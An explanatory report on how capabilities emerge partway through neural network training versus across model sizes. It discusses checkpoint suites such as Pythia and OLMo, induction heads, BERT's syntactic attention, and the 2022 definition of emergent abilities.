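# How new capabilities emerge during neural network training, and how this differs from emergence with scale

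## What does it mean for a capability to appear during training?

A capability emerges during training when a neural network becomes able to do a task partway through a single training run. Copies of the network from early in the run fail at the task and later copies succeed, although the network's design has stayed the same. Sometimes the change follows a long stretch in which the usual measures of progress barely moved. Emergence with scale is a difference between separate networks, where a large finished model can do something that a small finished model cannot.

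### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. A language model improves by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is".

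The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 at every position. The pre-training loss is the average over a large body of general text.

Calculus supplies the rest. For each weight, the training program computes how the loss would change if that weight moved a little; the full set of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

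new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Practical optimizers refine this rule but follow the same principle. Each update is called a training step and uses a fresh batch of text. In *Pythia*, the paper accompanying a family of openly published language models, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step, and about 300 billion over the full run of 143,000 steps. Training time can therefore be measured in steps or tokens.

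This training procedure includes no instructions for grammar or arithmetic. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify how the network learns from data, not how it should produce a given result. Any skills the model acquires are by-products of reducing the loss, and researchers have to look for them.

Studying a model at earlier points in training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. It also helps to have more than one run. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and may gain the same skill at different times.

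Most of the networks in this report are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for each earlier token and uses these weights to mix information from those tokens into the current position. Another part of the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout converts the resulting list (the hidden state) into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads (6 layers with 8 each), and the 12-billion-parameter model has 1,440.

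### Putting a date on a skill

In this research, a capability is defined as a task together with a criterion for success, because "the model can add" is too vague to tie to a point in training. For example, the criterion for adding two-digit numbers might be getting at least half of a fixed list of sums exactly right, with a fixed wording of the question. The capability emerges at the first checkpoint that meets the criterion.

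Studies use quite different criteria to decide when a capability has appeared. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested single prompts. One prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model passed if its most probable next token was 9. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, used 91 small tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and counted a capability as present from the first checkpoint whose accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold. They also tried a relative threshold, set at a fraction of the model's best accuracy on the task at any point in training.

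An invented series of scores makes it plain how much hangs on such choices.

| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 2% | 4% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 82% | 78% |

With a pass mark of 20%, the skill emerges at step 4,000. With 50% it emerges at step 5,000, and with 80% at step 7,000, though the score falls below 80% again at the next checkpoint. A relative mark of half the best score is 41% here, which also gives step 5,000. But under a relative mark, a run that never scored above 10% would count as having acquired the skill when it reached 5%, and few people would call that being able to do the task. Liu and colleagues found that different models acquire skills in a consistent order when the mark is fixed, but not when it is relative.

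If the developer had saved only steps 4,000 and 8,000, the 50% mark would give step 8,000, the 80% mark would give no date, and a rise that took several checkpoints would look like a single jump from 31% to 78%. Baherwani and colleagues reduce this problem by using the midpoint between the first success and the checkpoint before it. For the 50% mark, that gives step 4,500 with the full series and step 6,000 with the sparse one, so the dates are closer but still differ. They also assume that once a model gets a prediction right, it continues to get it right. They checked this for their prompts, but it may not hold for noisy accuracy scores, as the dip at step 8,000 illustrates.

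Researchers often test widely spaced checkpoints because testing every one takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, which they say were roughly 20 billion tokens apart. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, with none between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so a skill that appeared at step 4,000 would be dated to step 13,000. Any published point of emergence is therefore safest to read as an interval.

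### New, abrupt and unforeseen

The word "emergence" often implies that a skill is new, that it appeared abruptly, and that nobody predicted it. CSET traces some of the confusion between these claims to the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper's formal definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but the paper clearly also uses the term to suggest suddenness and unpredictability. People conflate the same claims when they discuss training runs, which matters because each claim needs different evidence.

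Showing that a skill is new requires giving the same test at an earlier and a later checkpoint and comparing the scores with chance, since an untrained network gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Generalizing about models of a given kind also requires several seeds, because a single run can mislead about whether and how a skill appears. On the counting prompt, Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten seeds succeeded by the end of training at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, while some seeds of smaller models never did. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some seeds give a smooth trend across model sizes and others a sudden one.

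Showing that a capability appears abruptly requires a definition of "fast" and checkpoints close enough together to capture the skill when it is only partly learned. One thousand steps of Pythia's training are only 0.7% of the run, so a change over that span looks instantaneous on a chart of the whole run, even though the model processes 2.1 billion tokens of text in that time. The choice of score also matters, because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump.

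Many new skills develop gradually. *How2Everything* (2026) includes scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model family, on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 4.74 at step 93,000, 7.66 at step 371,000 and 10.43 at the end of pretraining, near step 929,000, with no sudden jump between these checkpoints. The score then more than doubled, to 22.29, after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected data. This rise coincided with the change in training data, and without scores from within the stage, we can't tell whether it was sudden.

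Whether a skill was unforeseen depends on what people expected rather than on the network, so the evidence has to be a forecast recorded beforehand. Critics of emergence have used smoother scores to explain sudden jumps, but CSET notes that researchers devised these scores after the jumps were known, which leaves open whether the scores could have been used to predict one. Competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley did record forecasts in advance. The 2021 forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, and the next year's forecasts were much better.

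A quick change can also be predictable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models with many seeds, and the models began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed. We would therefore expect another such model to do so at about the same step.

### What a failed test leaves open

A checkpoint that fails a test may still have the skill, though the discussion so far assumes it does not. CSET notes that evaluations can generally establish that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its mathematics without further training, so a checkpoint that fails a question may pass when the prompt is worded better.

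A little more training can have a similar effect. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 2.46 trillion tokens and trained it for another 1,000 steps on the same dataset while lowering the learning rate to zero. Its scores on text prediction and downstream tasks improved. Those steps added less than 0.2% to the training data, so the model seems unlikely to have learned much from scratch during them. Scores from checkpoints in the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high, presumably also understate the model's capabilities.

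In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden state can hold the information for a task before the readout can express it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as input, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was close to perfect by training step 512, while the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random numbers stayed near chance, so the information came from the hidden state.

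He and colleagues then trained four 31-million-parameter models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner, but the final losses of all four models were within 0.06 of each other. Apparently, a skill can appear earlier or later in training without much change in the final loss.

It is less clear how far this undermines dates based on outputs. The probe is trained on labelled answers, which the model never receives, and it only chooses between two options. By the definition above, a network at step 512 that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural but picks the verb at random has an ingredient of the skill, but not the skill itself. The lag is also largest early in training, so early dates are the most doubtful. Still, "absent" has to mean that the model fails a particular test, presented in a particular way.

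### The public checkpoint collections

None of these measurements is possible without the intermediate checkpoints, and developers have usually published only the last one. When Biderman and colleagues surveyed the well-known model families, they counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI led, has 154. The schedule is as follows:

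- step 0, the untrained network
- steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512
- every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000

Saving checkpoints at doubling steps gives the most detail where a network changes fastest, but checkpoints are sparse just after the doubling ends. He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganizes between step 512 and about step 1,600, and only one public checkpoint falls inside that window.

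The original Pythia suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. A difference between two sizes at the same step therefore cannot come from the training data. Researchers can also reconstruct every batch, which lets them run controlled experiments. Biderman and colleagues went back to checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the remainder, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. This reduced measured gender bias.

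The suite originally lacked repeated training runs with different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine more seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, producing about 7,000 new checkpoints. There is no such set of seeds for models above 410 million parameters.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extended the approach to longer training. Groeneveld and colleagues released models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, with hundreds of checkpoints and enough information to reconstruct the order of the data. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, covers models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and also makes the later stages of training public.

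The newest collection returns to small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters as a modern counterpart to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The collection has 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. But only a fifth of the models' layers use full attention, so findings about attention heads in Pythia may not carry over to them.

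## How does this differ from emergence with model size?

Pythia provides 154 training checkpoints for each of eight model sizes, so researchers can compare models across sizes or across training. If P(N, t) is the score on a fixed test for a model with N parameters after t training tokens, then emergence with scale is a change in P as N varies among fully trained models, and emergence during training is a change in P as t increases with N fixed.

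The table below gives invented scores for a family of three models on a set of addition problems. The pass mark is 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | After 3 billion tokens | After 30 billion tokens | After 300 billion tokens (end of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 1% | 4% | 62% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 55% | 90% |

The last column shows addition emerging with model size, between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. The middle row shows it emerging during training, between 30 and 300 billion tokens. Both claims are correct and rely on the same 62% score, but neither implies the other. If the 10-billion-parameter model had scored 1% throughout, the middle row would still show emergence during training. If the 1-billion-parameter model had scored 62% at all three checkpoints, the last column would still show emergence with model size.

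The size threshold also depends on when training stops. At 30 billion tokens, only the largest model passes, which would put the threshold between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The smallest model fails, perhaps because it is too small to learn addition, or perhaps because it needs more than 300 billion tokens.

Pythia provides a real example. Biderman and colleagues asked the models arithmetic and trivia questions and checked whether accuracy was higher for numbers and names that occur more often in the training data. This correlation appeared after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but was largely absent from smaller ones. They therefore describe it both as a phase change in training and as an emergent property of larger models. However, the correlation is a statistical relationship rather than a skill, and models below 1 billion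 parameters rarely answered correctly even late in training, so word frequency could have little effect on their accuracy.

### The 2022 definition and its compute axis

The best-known definition of emergence in language models covers changes with model size, but not changes during training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They surveyed published results, and each point in their main charts is a separate model. Scores stay near chance for the smaller models and rise well above it for the larger ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, scores rose at 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

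Scale has three main ingredients: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use a standard approximation to relate them:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and D is the number of tokens processed by the end of training. The survey's main charts have C on the horizontal axis, and C is proportional to model size times training time.

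In the invented table, the 1-billion-parameter model at 300 billion tokens and the 10-billion-parameter model at 30 billion tokens have both used about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, and both pass. Every entry at or below 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations fails. A chart of these scores against compute would show a single jump, but not whether a model got past it by being larger or by training for longer.

In the published results, training time hardly varied. Many developers trained every model in a family on the same number of tokens, so compute rose in proportion to size. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example, has 13.5 times as many parameters as the 13-billion version and used about 13.5 times the compute. Wei and colleagues also plotted scores against parameter count, and attribute the similar shape of the curves to this proportionality. The charts therefore cannot separate the effect of size from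 that of compute. A better choice of models would not completely remove the problem, because a larger model uses more compute per token. With equal compute, the larger of two models must therefore train on less text.

The charts also don't show what the smaller models would have learned from several times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the time, and most had trained on about 300 billion tokens. An ability "absent" from the smaller models in such a family was absent after about that much training.

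Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher, on more data with about as much compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher, and beat it on a wide range of other tasks.

Wei and colleagues cite Gopher and Chinchilla when they concede that no single proxy captures every aspect of scale. They report that above-chance performance on groups of MMLU topics emerges at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, and they list the same compute for both. Compute looks like the better measure in that case, but it doesn't explain the results on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, while Google's PaLM was above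 chance with 62 billion parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They advise treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables, and they also try plotting it against a model's loss, which is its error on a fixed body of text. Later work developed this idea into the claim that loss can stand in for both size and training time.

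The definition is therefore most reliable within one model family, where data and design stay the same. Even there, a failure at the largest available size is weak evidence that larger models would fail too. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, which kept the same general design, later succeeded at 540 billion parameters.

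### What each comparison can show

Two models of different sizes are separate networks, and no series of updates turns one into the other. Their parts often do not correspond. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers with 8 heads each but represents each token with 2,048 numbers instead of 1,024. The fifth head in layer 20 of the smaller model, for example, has no particular counterpart in the larger one. The learning rate also varies across the suite and is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

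Chance differences between runs can also create the appearance of a size threshold. Suppose that 30% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a task, depending on the random seed. A researcher who trains one of each has a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed. This result would suggest that only large models can learn the task, even though some small ones do. Zhao and colleagues argue that many apparent breakthroughs arise this way, because runs of the same size split into successful and unsuccessful groups, and the probability of success changes continuously with size.

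With two checkpoints from the same run, the later weights are the earlier weights plus all the updates in between, and every head and layer keeps its place. This allows several kinds of investigation:

- **Locating the change.** Baherwani and colleagues used binary search: test a checkpoint in the middle, keep the half in which failure turns into success, and repeat. About eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints, as long as the model doesn't lose the skill again.
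- **Comparing the weights** on either side of the change, since each weight has an exact counterpart.
- **Transplanting parts.** Baherwani and colleagues imposed attention patterns from the later checkpoint on the earlier one and recovered most of the missing performance.

A transplant is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it tests whether the changed part is enough to produce the skill in a network that otherwise lacks it. No test this direct is available for two finished models of different sizes.

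A single training run cannot show that a larger model would gain the same skill, because it fills in only one row of the table. A larger model often will gain it, but establishing this takes runs at other sizes, and larger models sometimes do worse. Wei and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on which larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. Conversely, the 90% in the corner of the invented table does not show when the largest model learned addition, or how quickly.

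### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller finished run

The three checkpoints in the middle column of the table usually differ from models whose training was planned to end at 30 billion tokens, because the learning rates differ. Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end of the run. At 30 billion tokens, a run planned for 300 billion still has a high learning rate, whereas a run planned for 30 billion has finished lowering it. Strictly speaking, P therefore depends on a third quantity, the planned length of the run.

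*EvoLM* (2025) compares full training runs of various lengths with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints performed worse than the fully trained models. *EvoLM* attributes the gap to the learning-rate decay that the checkpoints lacked and to the repeated passes over the data that the shorter runs had completed.

Treating the middle of a long training run as equivalent to a shorter run has already misled researchers about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers make models 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommend increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They trace part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule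 for all runs. Loss is higher midway through a long run than at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule, so the earlier study underestimated how well models train on less data.

A newer kind of learning-rate schedule makes the comparison fairer. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that keeps the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. When the developers wanted a finished model, they copied the current state and lowered the learning rate to zero in the copy, while the main run continued unchanged. With enough such branches, researchers could fill a grid with finished models. However, every cell requires extra training, and each finished model has trained somewhat past the checkpoint it branched from.

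### How one word came to cover both

The vocabulary goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how quantitative changes can produce qualitatively different phenomena. Steinhardt (2021) applied the idea to machine learning in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He defined emergence as qualitative change in behaviour that comes from "varying a quantitative parameter", without specifying which parameter. His examples included arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 with a 30-fold increase in model size, and the first experiments on grokking, in which Power and colleagues obtained similar capabilities just by training a network for longer.

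Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) refers more narrowly to increases in scale, though it includes grokking among its examples. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from this post and restricted it to model scale. CSET describes their paper as the most cited on the phenomenon, so most people encountered a definition that left out training time.

Steinhardt's follow-up, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, offers a plausible explanation for emergence both during training and with model size. A simple strategy often works best for a small model with little data, but a more complex one overtakes it as size and data grow. For example, writing out intermediate reasoning lowers the scores of small models and raises those of very large ones. In that example, people switch the strategy by changing the prompt, but a network can also switch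 internally during training, when a new feature becomes more predictive than the one it relied on. The explanation does not predict the model size or training step at which the switch will occur.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed both kinds of emergence in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares sudden improvement to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Practice corresponds most naturally to training time, but Barak uses the analogy to discuss whether sudden improvements with scale are an artefact of scoring. He concludes that some are not, because many real tasks require every step in a series to go right.

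His first example is the original GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. According to the essay, the model's ability to classify sentiment "jumped" at some point during training. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe the evidence differently. They tested whether a model trained only to predict text could do other tasks without further training. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a sentence from a film review and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They devised similar tests for grammar, reading comprehension and ambiguous pronouns, and plotted the scores against the number of training updates.

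"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" reports that GPT-1's performance on these tests "steadily increases over training". OpenAI reported accuracy of about 80% on the sentiment test, and scores no better than chance for networks with random weights. The model had clearly acquired new abilities during training, but the paper's description doesn't support a sudden jump. That description covers all the tests together, so performance on one may have risen faster than on the rest. The result also comes from a single model size. GPT-1's successor, GPT-2, was a separate model with about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so size and data changed together.

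## Which language-model observations showed skills appearing partway through training?

GPT-1's scores on sentiment and grammar rose steadily during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a later study from the AI company Anthropic, reports the best-known abrupt change. The study followed 34 transformers through training and found that models of very different sizes became much better at using earlier text, all during the same short stretch of training.

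In-context learning means using information in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. The term often refers to tasks in which the prompt contains a few worked examples, but Olsson and colleagues used it more broadly, for any improvement in prediction that comes from having more earlier text in the context.

### A two-step copying circuit

Text often repeats itself, so if any token A was followed by some token B earlier in a sequence, B is a good guess for what comes next when A appears again. A transformer can make this guess with a circuit of two attention heads.

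To decide where to look, a head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. In the first layer, the key at B depends on B alone, so a query from the second A cannot single out "the token that came after A". The circuit gets round this in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now also carries the information that A came before.
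2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query that matches "preceded by A". Most of its weight goes to B, and its output raises B's score as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works on sequences the model has never seen. Olsson and colleagues tested for this by giving the models a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, so that memorized phrases couldn't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and also raised that next token's score. In the large models they identified the heads by this behaviour alone, because they could trace the mechanism through the weights only in small ones.

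### The jump in the in-context learning score

The in-context learning score compares how well a model predicts at two positions in a text:

score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Both losses are averages over many texts. Olsson and colleagues write the difference with either sign; with the sign used here, a higher score means a larger benefit from the extra context. The score is measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A score of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

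In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there for the rest of the run. In the small models, the rise came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a small bump, where it briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Few skills visibly affect this curve because it averages over all kinds of text. An improvement in arithmetic, for example, would be far too small to see.

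Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes. They cannot form the circuit, because the induction head needs information that another head writes in an earlier layer. This difference between one-layer and deeper models is technically a case of emergence with model size. Above one layer, size made hardly any difference to the score, which was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so it largely cancels out of the score.

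The changes in individual predictions fit the copying explanation well. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain this mistake.

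Olsson and colleagues also looked for an outside trigger, such as a scheduled change in the training settings, and concluded there was none. This conclusion is less certain for the small models, because their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the beginning of the change.

### Making the circuit easier, and taking it out

If induction heads cause the jump, then a network that can form them more easily should improve sooner. To test this, Olsson and colleagues built models with "smeared keys", in which each key is a mixture of two neighbouring ones:

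new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key at B describes A, and a single head can do what otherwise takes two. With this modification, a one-layer model went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. A two-layer model went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. The experiment covered only these two depths.

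This is good evidence because the hypothesis could easily have failed the test. But smeared keys give a head access to the previous token for any purpose, so they may have made other useful computations easier.

In the other intervention, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from models that had already formed them. They ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the attention patterns held at their recorded values. Because the patterns stay fixed, removing a previous-token head does not disable the induction head that relies on it, so the test mainly measures what each head contributes directly to the output. They did this more than 50,000 times, across heads and checkpoints.

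In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, apparently because the model got worse at predictions it could make without the context, which left more room for copying from the context to help. Removing heads gives results that are harder to interpret in ordinary transformers, which also contain MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. An MLP may depend on two heads together, or may malfunction if one is removed, so the damage from removing a head does not directly measure its importance.

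The evidence is much weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't remove heads from these models, because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the model. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, saved at doubling intervals, compared with 200 for each small one. Most of the large models have one checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so only one falls inside the window. With so few checkpoints, two gradual changes could look like simultaneous jumps.

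There may also be a common cause. The models may have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. Large models have more heads and more room for such mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore described their broadest claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, as a hypothesis with indirect support.

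Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research independently replicated part of the study, finding the circuit in two-layer attention-only models and then replacing the heads' attention with simple rules. Always attending to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a basic induction rule reversed only about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. The standard description of an induction head is evidently a simplification, even in a tiny model.

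### Syntax in BERT

The second case concerns grammar in a different kind of model, BERT, which Google released in 2018. Training hides 15% of the tokens, and BERT learns to predict them from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch to find out when the models acquired attention heads that specialize in syntax.

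In a standard grammatical analysis, most words depend on another word, their parent. In "a bird that builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" on "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads put most of their weight on one type of link, such as the one between a verb and its object. To measure this, Chen and colleagues took the word with the strongest attention to or from a given word as the head's predicted parent for that word. They picked the most accurate head for each type of link and calculated the overall share of correct parents on 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammatical structure. This share is called the unlabeled attachment score.

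They tested the grammar of the model's predictions with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). The model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

They dated each change by the point t at which a score f turned upwards most sharply, the maximum of

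[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain just after t and the second is the gain just before.

In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score shot up at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy turned upwards a little later. With 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the drop runs from about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with 13 million tokens, which should presumably be 13 billion.)

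The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues measured the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. Both measures can change smoothly, so the jumps were not a product of all-or-nothing scoring. Five public BERT runs from another group showed a similar pattern within the first 20,000 steps, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show which change came first.

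Chen and colleagues then interfered with training by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss column is the prediction loss alone.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
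|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

With suppression throughout, neither the attention score nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump, and BLiMP accuracy was still well behind at 300,000 steps. The BLiMP averages have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points, so the small differences in those columns mean little, but a gap of 13 points is less likely to be noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical capabilities, which is too strong for BLiMP as a whole. An accuracy of 62% is still above chance, and they note that the suppressed model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. Rewarding syntactic attention made the prediction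 loss much worse without clearly improving grammar.

The suppressed models also had an earlier drop in loss, at about 6,000 steps, when they improved at using distant context. Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to a competing strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps made its jump earlier and larger. It also gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, though this loss advantage was gone by 300,000. Longer suppression weakened the jump and eventually prevented it, even after the penalty ended. Lifting the penalty during the early drop in loss produced the worst models.

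The penalty may do more than remove syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models attended less to nearby words, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poorer use of local context. Chen and colleagues accept that the important structure might be something closely associated with syntactic attention, rather than exactly what they measured. In their favour, when the intervention moved the jump in attention, the improvement in grammar still came after it.

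### What the interventions add

In both studies, the initial evidence was that an internal structure and a capability appeared at nearly the same time. Coincidence is unlikely in such a narrow window, but the two could share a common cause. The order of events in BERT is slightly more informative. Syntactic attention jumped before grammar improved, so better grammar cannot have caused the jump. Something else could still have caused both, with a longer delay for grammar.

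Comparing only finished models would have made syntactic attention seem irrelevant to grammar. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. But all these models had presumably acquired syntactic attention, and if a certain amount is enough, differences above that amount need not affect the score.

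*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the capability to develop. To show that, researchers have to change the formation itself. They did this with smeared keys, which made it easier, and with the syntax penalty, which made it harder.

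Altered and unaltered networks in a training intervention are separate runs, so they can differ by chance. Chen and colleagues used three seeds per treatment, while Olsson and colleagues had one run per model. Having a single run is a greater concern for the shift in timing at two layers than for the one-layer smeared-key model, which did something that ordinary one-layer models cannot do at all.

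In both studies, the altered runs help to explain a change that takes place within an ordinary run, at a fixed model size.

### What later work confirmed and what it narrowed

Later work supports the finding that induction heads form abruptly and early in training, but the number of tokens this takes varies. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the number of sequences per step and the length of each sequence, with no detectable effect of model size. They estimate that doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. The timing was stable across three seeds. Induction heads did not form at all with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short texts contain too little repetition.

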